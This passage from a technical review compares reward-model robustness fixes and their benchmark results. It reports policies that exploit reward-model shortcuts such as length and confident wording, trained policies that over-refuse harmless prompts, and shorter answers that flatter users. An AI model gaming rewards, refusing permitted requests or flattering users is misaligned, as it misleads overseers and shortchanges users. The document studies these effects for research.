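with ½ for the comparison of a with itself. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model that can fit any scores.

One of their proofs contains a small example. Three groups of annotators value three answers as follows:

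| Group | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of annotators | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of annotators | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of annotators | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Answer a has by far the highest average value, and 60% of annotators prefer it to each of the others. But b has a higher Borda count than a, because 90% of annotators prefer b to c, while only 60% prefer a to c. The Bradley-Terry score for b is about 0.15 higher than the score for a, so the reward model predicts that b beats a 54% of the time, when it actually does so 40% of the time.

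The training loss caused this failure, not the use of a single score. The majority's order, a over b over c, is consistent, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 could express it, but training with this loss produced a different order. The reversal needs at least three answers to a prompt, because Borda count and majority agree when there are only two.

Average value is harder to recover. Suppose everyone values answer a at 0, while half the annotators value answer b at 3 and half at −1, so b is better on average. If the two halves instead valued b at 1 and −3, b would be worse on average, but comparisons would still split 50:50. No model can tell these cases apart from comparisons alone, however many outputs it has. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average value if disagreement is random in the same way for every answer.

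Their experiment is the best evidence on whether a single score can capture two aims. They trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. With the original labels, a single scalar model learned to distinguish the types of prompt, scoring responses to harmful requests on harmlessness and responses to ordinary ones on helpfulness. The aims conflicted only once the model could not tell which one a label reflected, which they arranged by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite aim.

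They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt (one designed to trick a model into misbehaving) above a safe answer. They also measured accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. Both are in per cent:

| Training labels | Output and ranking rule | Harmful answer preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | One score | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmless | One score | 3.7 | 49.5 |
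| Both | One score | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Both | Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Both | Mean and variance, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Both | Ten-level distribution, ranked by mean | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Both | Ten-level distribution, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The last four rows come from models that predict a spread of possible scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the 1st percentile of that spread penalises those on which the two criteria disagree. The base model and data stay the same, so this is controlled evidence in favour of richer outputs. However, the extra outputs helped only when answers were ranked by the 1st percentile, which still reduces each answer to one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not test harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so some of the gain may have come with more over-refusal.

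The predicted spreads also help detect hidden criteria. The share of variation that the visible text explains is

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within answers).

This measure was 0.89 for helpful labels, 0.77 for harmless labels and 0.53 for both together. A developer could compute it for each category of training data, before and after a fix adds new labels. RRM also adds a little hidden context when it labels refusals taken from other prompts as the losing responses.

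If the criterion is known, the simplest fix is to add it to the model's input. *Omni-Reward* (2025) trains a Bradley-Terry model with scores r(c, x, y), where c is a written statement of what the user prefers. The model still outputs a single score, but the same answer can score high under one criterion and low under another.

### Scores that have to be comparable across prompts

Some uses compare scores across prompts, as when a developer keeps every answer that scores above 5 as training material. But Bradley-Terry training leaves each prompt's scores with an arbitrary offset, so a 5 in maths need not mean the same as a 5 in chat. If maths scores run 4 points lower, the cutoff discards good proofs and keeps mediocre chat answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which sets out a theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

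More outputs would not solve this either, because each score trained on comparisons would have an arbitrary offset of its own. Absolute ratings would help, and so might a constraint that links prompts during training. Hong and colleagues propose one called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization. Their loss is

Bradley-Terry loss + λM²,

where M is the mean of all the scores in a training batch, chosen and rejected together, and λ sets the strength.

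Averaged over random batches of B pairs, the penalty equals λ(μ² + V/B). Here μ is the mean score over the whole dataset, and V measures how much the average score of a pair varies from prompt to prompt. So the penalty pulls the overall mean toward zero and, more weakly, discourages different offsets for different prompts. It doesn't limit the gap between the two scores in a pair, since scores of 10 and −10 average to zero.

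Hong and colleagues designed the penalty to reduce overfitting, not to make prompts comparable. They found that Bradley-Terry training makes the hidden states vary more and more in magnitude, and that the penalty reduces this variation. They say the penalty pushes hardest against extreme scores, but the loss they print pushes every score in a batch equally, by λM/B. The gradient they print would be correct for a penalty on the average squared score, so either the formula or the explanation seems to be wrong.

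These are their RM-Bench accuracies for 8B models trained on Skywork's preference data, in per cent:

| λ | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2 | 62.1 | 53.4 | 95.9 | 88.4 | 74.0 | 47.8 |
| 0.0001 | 70.0 | 61.4 | 52.9 | 95.1 | 87.4 | 74.3 | 47.9 |
| 0.001 | 70.1 | 61.2 | 53.9 | 95.4 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 52.1 |
| 0.01 | 70.0 | 60.1 | 53.1 | 96.0 | 81.9 | 72.5 | 55.7 |

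At the strongest setting, no category score changes by more than 2 points, and the drop in maths could easily be noise. But accuracy rises by 7.9 points on hard comparisons and falls by 6.5 on easy ones. The category scores don't show this shift because each one averages over easy, normal and hard comparisons.

The top row is Skywork's published model, not a rerun, so other differences in training may have contributed to the shift in accuracy. But going from the weakest to the strongest penalty also raises hard accuracy by 7.8 points and lowers easy accuracy by 5.5. All the models have one output, so changing the loss was enough to alter the balance between easy and hard comparisons.

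Hong and colleagues also trained a small policy with the λ = 0.001 model. Its answers were 39% shorter than those of a policy trained with Skywork's model, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.0% instead of 8.4%. (The 7% gain in their abstract is this difference in relative terms.)

### ArmoRM: nineteen ratings combined into one score

ArmoRM starts from a trained Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama 3 8B. Wang and colleagues replaced its last layer with one trained to predict 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness, safety and code readability, and kept the other layers frozen. They then subtracted enough of the verbosity rating from each rating to make the two uncorrelated on UltraFeedback. A small network takes the prompt and outputs nonnegative weights g₁(x) to g₁₉(x) that add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the adjusted ratings.

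Each rating is a linear function of the hidden state h. Leaving out terms that are the same for every answer to a prompt, the final score is therefore

R(x, y) = w(x) · h(x, y), with w(x) = g₁(x)w₁ + … + g₁₉(x)w₁₉,

where wᵢ holds the last-layer weights for the i-th adjusted rating. So ArmoRM is a scalar reward model whose last-layer weights depend on the prompt. It repairs the length example in just this way.

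Its RewardBench accuracies, next to those of the model it started from, are:

| Category | Bradley-Terry model | ArmoRM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 | −2.5 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 | +11.7 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 | +4.4 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 | +10.9 |

The lower layers never changed, so the information behind these gains must already have been in the original model's hidden states. The original last layer, which applied the same weights to every prompt, did not fully use that information. The drop on chat is about 2.5 standard errors in the unpaired calculation, so ArmoRM's own results are uneven across categories.

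It is unclear which part of the design produced the gains. The length correction could account for some of the gain on Chat Hard, and the training data could account for some of the gain on reasoning. The ten preference datasets used to train the prompt-dependent weights include 80,000 pairs from the second phase of PRM800K, the source of RewardBench's maths items. Wang and colleagues did not train a fixed set of last-layer weights on the same data with the same frozen layers. That comparison would have separated the effect of the design from the effect of the data.

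Later results suggest that a reward model trained on good data can do as well without multiple ratings. *RM-R1*, by Chen and colleagues, compares ArmoRM with Skywork's 8B model, which gives a single Bradley-Terry score. Skywork's model scores higher on RewardBench (92.5 to 90.4), RM-Bench (70.1 to 67.7) and RMB, a benchmark of 49 real-world scenarios (69.3 to 64.6), though it starts from a slightly newer version of Llama.

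### RM-R1: written judgements

RM-R1 comes with better controls. Chen and colleagues trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on the same preference data with and without written reasoning:

| Training data | Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Answer only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Full | Learn from written judgements, then answer only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| Full | Write a judgement, then answer (RM-R1) | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
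| 9,000 examples | Answer only | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| 9,000 examples | Write a judgement, then answer | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |

Reasoning adds 7.1 points on RMB and 3.7 on RM-Bench, but only 0.5 on RewardBench. The models with reasoning and the answer-only models both read two answers and name a winner, so the comparison tests how writing a judgement affects a pairwise model and provides no evidence against scalar scores.

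The gain seems to come mainly from the computation the model does when it writes a judgement before answering. The model in the second row learned from the same written judgements but answered without writing any, and it did little better than the answer-only model. So the judgements, which came from stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seem to have taught it little that the bare labels didn't, though its later training may have erased some of what it had learned. In another test, Chen and colleagues raised a 14B model's reasoning limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens in both training and use, and accuracy improved.

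They also tested whether it helps to sort each prompt into chat or reasoning before judging it. Adding this step changed RewardBench accuracy by −0.7 points in Chat, +0.1 in Chat Hard, +0.8 in Safety and +2.1 in Reasoning. Choosing a standard to suit the prompt therefore helped somewhat, mostly in Reasoning. A scalar model could in principle learn to do the same.

Smaller models benefit less from reasoning. The 7B version of RM-R1 based on Qwen averages 73.9% over the three benchmarks, while Skywork's 8B scalar model, whose preference data overlap heavily with RM-R1's, averages 77.5%. *Think Twice* (2025) notes that small reasoning models trail even the weaker scalar ones, though it finds that scalar models stop improving with size. Reasoning can also be combined with scalar training. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) trains a model to reason in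 writing before it judges, and still uses the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

### RMGAP: one set of answers, several preferences

If reward models that output a single score have difficulty applying different standards to different prompts, a benchmark that changes the standard while keeping the answers fixed should reveal it. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is such a benchmark, with 1,097 items in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each item has four acceptable answers in different styles and, for each answer, a prompt that makes it the best choice. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits a request for precise wording, while a chatty explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which test whether the ranking stays the same.

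Guessing would give 50% on pairs and 25% when choosing the best of four. A selection of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Method | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Trained scalar score | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Writes a full ranking | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | Rates each answer separately | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
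| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifier | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Writes a full ranking | 58.2 | 36.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Rates each answer separately | 43.8 | 20.0 | 49.4 |

Skywork's 8B scalar model matches Qwen3-235B, a general model almost 30 times its size, and is much more consistent. The comparison favors the scalar model, because Skywork trained it on preference data while Zhou and Li only prompted Qwen3-235B. They also didn't test a model trained to write judgements, such as RM-R1. Even so, scoring answers one at a time did not put the scalar model at a disadvantage.

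The three Qwen2.5-7B rows use the same model and differ only in method, yet accuracy on pairs ranges from 43.8% to 66.8%. The lowest figure is below chance, perhaps because written ratings often tie and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. So how a developer extracts a judgement can matter more than the kind of model.

The best scalar model scores lowest on reasoning (65.9%, against 73.1% in chat and 73.2% in safety), but we can infer little from this about RewardBench's reasoning category. Zhou and Li checked that all the reasoning answers were correct, so they differ only in style. Their safety prompts are all harmless and they removed refusals, so the safety score doesn't measure whether a model rewards refusing harmful requests. Language models also wrote the answers and the tailored prompts, so real users' preferences may be easier or harder to satisfy.

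### Controls for a suspected scalar limit

To test whether using a single score causes the harm in some categories, a developer can train several versions of the model with the robustness fix, each differing from the plain single-score version in one respect. All versions need the same base model, preference pairs and number of updates.

| Change to the plain scalar model | What a recovery in the lost category would suggest |
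|---|---|
| Last-layer weights that depend on the prompt | One set of last-layer weights could not suit every category |
| The labelling criterion added to the input | Annotators or data sources used different hidden criteria |
| A larger base model | The categories were competing for capacity |
| Written reasoning before the score | The model needed more computation |
| Both answers read together, with a letter as output | Preferences form cycles, or direct comparison makes judging easier |

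Only the last change removes the single score, and even if performance recovers with it, confirming the cause would require counting preference cycles. The existing evidence is weak. In Wang and colleagues' results, a pairwise Llama 3 8B model scores 94.7% on reasoning and a Bradley-Terry model of the same size scores 86.4%, but the results don't show whether both models were trained on the same data. On Chat Hard, the two score almost the same, at 65.8% and 65.1% respectively.

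## Testing the fixed model by optimizing against it

All the checks so far use answers collected in advance. A policy trained with a reward model generates new ones, and training pushes it towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including features that are rare in benchmark answers. A category score can therefore rise or fall without a matching change in the quality of the policy's answers. A fix may also cause the policy to switch from exploiting length to exploiting something else. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

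### What can happen when a fix removes one feature

Lamparth and colleagues first measure how much a reward model relies on each feature. Given features φ₁ to φ_K, such as length and confidence, they take a fixed set of answers and find the weights g₁ to g_K that make

g₁φ₁ + … + g_Kφ_K

the closest linear approximation to the score r. The basic fix subtracts the targeted feature's share:

r′ = r − gᵢφᵢ.

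On those same answers, r′ has zero weight on the targeted feature i and the old weights on all the others, so a check of feature i there always passes. Other fixes also count if they bring gᵢ closer to zero. RRM fits the scheme only loosely because it targets every property of an answer that does not depend on the prompt.

To judge a fix, they compare the policy that r would produce with the one that r′ would produce from the same starting point. The outcome depends on whether the answers' true quality changed on average, and on whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one did:

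| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution, neutral |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution, harmful |

The outcome can also depend on which answers the developer used to estimate gᵢ. In one simulation, changing only the average value of the targeted feature in those answers changed the outcome from a harmful substitution to a success with side effects.

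### Why no benchmark score can tell the outcomes apart

The central theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* is that success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection can all produce the same benchmark results. The proof constructs one example of each. Naming its three features length, confidence and quality makes it easier to follow.

1. True reward is quality alone, but the reward model's score is length + confidence + quality.
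2. In the benchmark answers, the three features are uncorrelated and equally variable. The reward model gives each a weight of 1, and the fix removes length, leaving confidence + quality.
3. Four starting policies write answers in which the features correlate differently. Rewarding one feature during training also raises any feature that correlates positively with it in the starting policy's answers. Removing the reward for length therefore changes average confidence by −corr(length, confidence)/β and average quality by −corr(length, quality)/β, where β is the price of drifting from the starting policy.
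4. The right correlations then produce each outcome. With β = 1:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The benchmark answers, their true quality and both versions of the reward model are the same in all four rows, so any score computed from them must also be the same, including accuracy by category or style. Adding a category doesn't help, because it only adds more fixed answers.

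In the substitution row, confidence falls. The definition counts a change in either direction, so "substitution" does not always mean that the policy has found a new shortcut. It would be more worrying if length and confidence had a correlation of −0.5 instead, meaning that the policy's shorter answers tended to be its more confident ones. Confidence would then rise by 0.5, and the proof would still hold.

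The theorem shows that outcomes can differ despite identical benchmark results, but not that they usually do. It also assumes that the benchmark answers are unlike the starting policy's. If the developer samples the test answers from that policy and knows β, they can estimate what the trained policy would write by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

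### What evidence is enough

According to a companion theorem, measuring true quality and every other spurious feature in both policies' answers always identifies the outcome. Those measurements define the outcomes, so the theorem follows almost directly from the definitions and is useful mainly as a list of what to measure.

Its assumptions are demanding. The developer needs a complete list of spurious features and the true quality of the policies' answers, which is available for maths but not for most chat. Each feature must also be able to vary while the others stay fixed, which isn't true of length and the number of exclamation marks, because a very short answer can't contain many. The theorem also compares the ideal policies for each reward, which real training only approximates.

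Because samples are finite, a change counts only if it exceeds its margin of error. Lamparth and colleagues deliberately do not correct for testing several features, so they err towards reporting a substitution.

### The length-penalty experiment

They then used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with a Skywork reward model. The penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens, with four runs of 600 steps at each setting. They tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and on TriviaQA, where the policy answers trivia questions in its own words. For each trivia answer, the policy also gave a probability that the answer was right.

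| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for correct answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers dropped when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

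The penalty worked as intended, and MMLU accuracy held steady. But at the highest setting, the policy got far more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence, and its confidence predicted less well which answers were right. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems.

The result again looks uneven across tasks, with multiple choice unharmed and open questions worse. A developer who saw only the two accuracies might suspect that the preference data lacks factual questions. Lamparth and colleagues offer a different explanation: reward models tend to favour confident wording, and a length penalty discourages hedging because it makes answers longer, so optimization that had increased length increased confidence instead.

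That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, and 15 of those came from lower accuracy. The penalty may have damaged accuracy more directly, with the rise in confidence as a by-product. The result would still count as harmful substitution, because the definition depends only on what changed, not why. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change, and they did not measure refusals. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

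They also did not score the penalised reward on a benchmark. So the experiment shows that a length fix can harm a policy in an unexpected place, but not that a benchmark would have missed the problem.

Optimization pressure can also shift to other features. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which policies trained with the same kind of penalty but a different reward model became overcautious and refused too often, though the evidence was only qualitative. Developers would probably first notice this overcaution as a change in the safety category.

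A length penalty could also favour answers that flatter the user by agreeing with them. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, the policy did not become consistently more or less likely to give way when the user objected.

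### Two published length corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two existing corrections, Huang and colleagues' calibration and Fein and colleagues' removal of a length direction. Fein and Lamparth both worked on this paper and on the one about removing a length direction, so they are comparing their own method with a competing one. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Each of five reward models then picked one answer per prompt, with and without the correction.

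When they pooled the answers to all the prompts, calibration cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares answers only to the same prompt, and there the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. These are the correlations within prompts, followed by the length-corrected win rates of the corrected model's picks against the uncorrected model's, in per cent:

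| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Calibrated | Direction removed | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

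Calibration made the picks significantly worse for two of the five reward models, and direction removal did so for one. Even the correlation within prompts was a poor predictor of which models' picks would get worse. Direction removal nearly eliminated that correlation for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but the model then had the lowest win rate in the table. Calibration left Skywork-Qwen-0.6B with the strongest correlation of all, yet its picks improved.

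Most of these win rates are within 2 points of an even split, and their length correction is imperfect. Lamparth and colleagues cite another group's study in which one model's length-corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on the answer length requested in its instructions. The retest also used a single untuned calibration setting, and tuning it for each reward model might have helped.

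The maths results also vary by reward model. On 807 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, calibration lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy by the 3.6 points already described but changed the other four models' accuracy by 0.6 points or less. Direction removal raised DeBERTa's accuracy by 3.6 points and changed the others' by at most 0.2 points. A correction that harms one team's reward model in maths may therefore be harmless to another's.

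The retest did not track confidence or other features in the selected answers, so its results can't show whether overcorrection or substitution made some cases worse.

### Thirty published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published fixes and found none with enough evidence to establish a clean success. Five, including the two corrections above, made answers worse in at least one setting. Twelve produced better policies or picks, but other spurious features were largely unmeasured. For the remaining 13, the published results don't isolate the fix's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

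Training a policy with RRM, one of the twelve, raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5% to 52.5%, so the fix is unlikely to have damaged the reward model overall. But AlpacaEval 2 tests general instruction following, so the gain doesn't show whether the reward model's lower reasoning score made the policy worse at maths. The *RRM* study also tracked only one feature of the policy's answers, their length.

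Crome is another of the twelve. It raised the same win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%, but its best-of-N picks refused harmless prompts 0.1 to 0.7 points more often than the baseline's at every N. The win rate alone would not have shown this small side effect. ArmoRM and patterning are among the 13 because neither study trained a policy or selected answers with the reward model.

### How well benchmark accuracy predicts policy results

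Benchmark accuracy still partly predicts how well a reward model works under optimization. According to a summary by Lamparth and colleagues, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N performance and 0.61 with results after PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The paper used the other reward models as the standard of quality. Liu and colleagues found that reward models with higher RM-Bench scores also gave larger best-of-N gains in maths and code, though they tested only one policy, Tulu-2-13B.

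Benchmarks are less useful for comparing reward models that are all fairly good. Malik and colleagues list six reward models whose RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them using PPO all averaged between 59.5 and 60.4 on other tasks. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that, of four reward models, the one that scored highest on RewardBench produced the weakest policy, though the four policies differed by only 1.2 points, with one run each.

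Results also depend on how well the reward model matches the policy. All six reward models on that list shared the policy's origins and were trained on similar prompts. Malik and colleagues found that reward models without that match could still do well on the benchmark and in best-of-N, yet lag behind in PPO. Best-of-N tests can therefore fail to reveal a problem that appears only when the policy changes.

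### A procedure for testing a fix

The following test adapts Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations to an uneven category result.

1. **Choose two policies from different model families.** One should be the policy that the developer intends to use.
2. **Collect new prompts for every category.** Maths prompts need known answers and code prompts need unit tests. Harmful prompts should be separate from harmless ones that sound dangerous.
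3. **Run best-of-64.** Each policy writes 64 answers per prompt, and the baseline and the fixed model choose from the same 64, so a paired test can compare their picks.
4. **Judge the picks by category, with an independent standard.** An AI judge that follows the same grading rules as the reward model may share its mistakes. An overall win rate, such as the paraphrase penalty's, can hide a loss in one category.
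5. **Track length, confidence and agreement with the user in the picks.** For confidence, the prompt can ask for a probability. For agreement, some prompts should include a suggested answer that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, because a fix can reduce both kinds of agreement.
6. **Confirm the result with a short training run if the reward model will train a policy.** This also makes it possible to test whether the policy abandons correct answers when a user objects. Best-of-N can't test that, because it leaves the policy unchanged.

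The developer should also compare the standard deviation of the scores before and after the fix. If the fix halves every score, training behaves as if β had doubled and the policy moves less. This weaker training could be mistaken for a loss of quality.

For the category that fell on the benchmark, the results suggest different explanations:

| Quality of the fixed model's answers | Tracked features other than the target | Likely explanation |
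|---|---|---|
| As good as the baseline's | Unchanged | The benchmark loss does not matter for these policies |
| Worse | Unchanged | Overcorrection, perhaps through lost information |
| Worse | Changed | Harmful substitution |
| Better | Changed | Success with side effects |

If the answers got worse, the developer can repeat the test with the fix at partial strength. If some strength improves on the baseline, Lamparth and colleagues take that as a sign that the full fix went too far. If none does, they conclude that the feature carried useful information, but this can be wrong. In the overcorrection row of their proof, length is purely spurious, yet removing any part of it lowers quality because longer answers from that policy also tend to be better.

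### Costs and blind spots

With 500 prompts in each of four categories, the two policies would generate 256,000 answers, and the two reward models would produce 512,000 scores. If exactly one of the two reward models picks a correct answer on 15% of prompts, 500 prompts per category give about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change. Detecting a 4-point change, the size of RRM's reasoning loss, with the same probability takes about 740 prompts per category.

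Training takes more compute because it needs repeated runs. Two policies, two reward models and four seeds make 16 runs. Lamparth and colleagues needed only one GPU at a time for their 3B policy, but their wide interval for TriviaQA suggests that four seeds may be too few to detect anything but a large effect. Testing chat also requires human readers or a carefully chosen AI judge.

Even a clean result covers only the features measured. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the reward model from their training experiment. The audit tested 17 suspect features and found 10 that the reward model favoured and an AI judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details. Tracking only length, confidence and agreement would miss both.

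Averages can also hide changes that cancel out, such as a policy becoming more confident in medicine and less confident in history. The choice of quality measure matters too, since MMLU alone would have shown no problem with the length penalty. A short run can end before problems appear. In the study that found overcautious refusals, the penalised policies' win rates declined only late in training.

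## Choosing a remedy for the category that lost accuracy

The right remedy depends on what caused the loss. Adding more maths pairs won't repair a benchmark whose correct solutions always come in a box, and repairing the benchmark won't restore information that the robustness fix removed from the reward model.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change may be noise | Train both models several more times | Leaves the fix and the data alone | Confirming a change of 1 or 2 points can take many runs |
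| The benchmark rewarded a shortcut | Give the cue to both answers or neither, then score again | Needs no retraining | The new scores aren't comparable with published ones, and other cues may remain |
| The added data diluted the category's own pairs | Add pairs for that category | Keeps the fix at full strength | Changes the mix again, so another category may fall |
| The fix removed useful information | Weaken the fix, or apply it only to some prompts | Often needs no retraining | A weaker fix leaves more of the shortcut, and a selective one needs a way to sort prompts |
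| Safety and helpfulness conflict over refusals | Write a refusal policy and relabel pairs to match | Makes the choice explicit | May only shift the model towards refusing or answering |
| The loss is real, but software can check the answers | Score the category separately | Style can't sway the check | Needs known answers or tests, and rejects some correct answers |

A developer who already has both models can easily try applying the fix selectively. Sending reasoning prompts to the baseline and everything else to RRM would raise the RewardBench average from 84.2, the score of the 9B RRM alone, to 85.1, but it requires running two 9B models and sorting every prompt. Prompt-dependent weights, like those in ArmoRM, could achieve something similar within one model.

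### Crome: rewriting one quality at a time

Crome, which Srivastava and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, trains a reward model to respond to the features that should affect its scores, while most robustness fixes only train it to ignore those that shouldn't.

For each prompt, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) first lists five qualities that matter in an answer. When a user asked for a table of two causes of global warming, the list was accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Format counts as a real quality because the user wanted a table, so the method doesn't need to treat formatting or length as spurious for every prompt.

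Gemini then rewrites answers to change one quality at a time, altering as little else as it can. It improves rejected answers and degrades chosen ones, and each rewrite is paired with its original for training. The improved rewrites are labeled better than their originals and the degraded ones worse, so Gemini's style should be a poor way to predict which answer is preferred.

Rewriting an answer to change one quality often changes others. For example, a more complete answer is usually longer. Crome therefore also takes two answers to the same prompt, puts them under an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie. In one example, two answers about the themes of a Renaissance comedy are labeled a tie under a question about computer cables. Some of these ties reuse the rewritten pairs, so the same two texts have a winner under one prompt and none under another, and no property of the texts alone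 can explain both labels.

The combined loss is

sum over pairs with a winner of −log σ(Δ) + λ × sum over ties of −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores and λ is 1. (The published formula has a minus sign before the second sum. That would reward large gaps between tied answers, so it must be a misprint.)

The method generates roughly 600,000 rewritten pairs and 60,000 ties from about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. A filter like RRM's then cuts the training set to about 3.5 times the original size, so more than three-quarters of the generated pairs go unused.

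### Crome's results by category

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with the baseline and RRM in the same six settings as their rerun of RRM. These are Crome's advantages on RewardBench, in percentage points:

| Base model and form | Compared with | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, pairwise | Baseline | −0.4 | +8.7 | +9.7 | +8.5 |
| | RRM | +0.4 | +1.3 | +12.4 | +7.1 |
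| Gemma-2-9B-IT, Bradley-Terry | Baseline | −1.0 | +7.0 | +14.8 | +4.5 |
| | RRM | −0.9 | −3.3 | +10.9 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | Baseline | −0.8 | +8.9 | +8.2 | +3.6 |
| | RRM | −0.8 | −3.1 | +7.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | Baseline | −0.3 | +12.4 | +10.9 | +9.3 |
| | RRM | −1.1 | −1.0 | +6.5 | +6.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | Baseline | −0.7 | +16.7 | +13.1 | +38.7 |
| | RRM | −2.0 | +6.3 | +7.5 | +6.0 |
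| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | Baseline | −1.5 | +15.4 | +9.8 | +4.1 |
| | RRM | −2.2 | +4.3 | +9.9 | +10.0 |

Crome scores higher than RRM on safety and reasoning in all six cases, but lower on Chat Hard in three and on chat in five. Compared with the baseline, Crome loses accuracy only on chat, by at most 1.5 points, whereas RRM's worst loss was 5.9 points. So Crome's results are less uneven than RRM's, at least on this benchmark.

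On RewardBench 2, the losses appear in other categories. Srivastava and colleagues report these accuracies for their 9B models in the published version of the paper:

| Category | Baseline | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 58.7 | 55.8 | 65.3 |
| Precise instruction following | 33.8 | 37.5 | 31.9 |
| Maths | 63.9 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| Safety | 54.9 | 57.3 | 66.7 |
| Focus | 58.6 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
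| Ties | 77.9 | 79.9 | 81.9 |

Crome beats RRM by about three standard errors on factuality and safety. Its losses on maths and instruction following are only about one standard error each, because those categories are small. Even so, the large reasoning gain on RewardBench does not appear on the newer maths questions.

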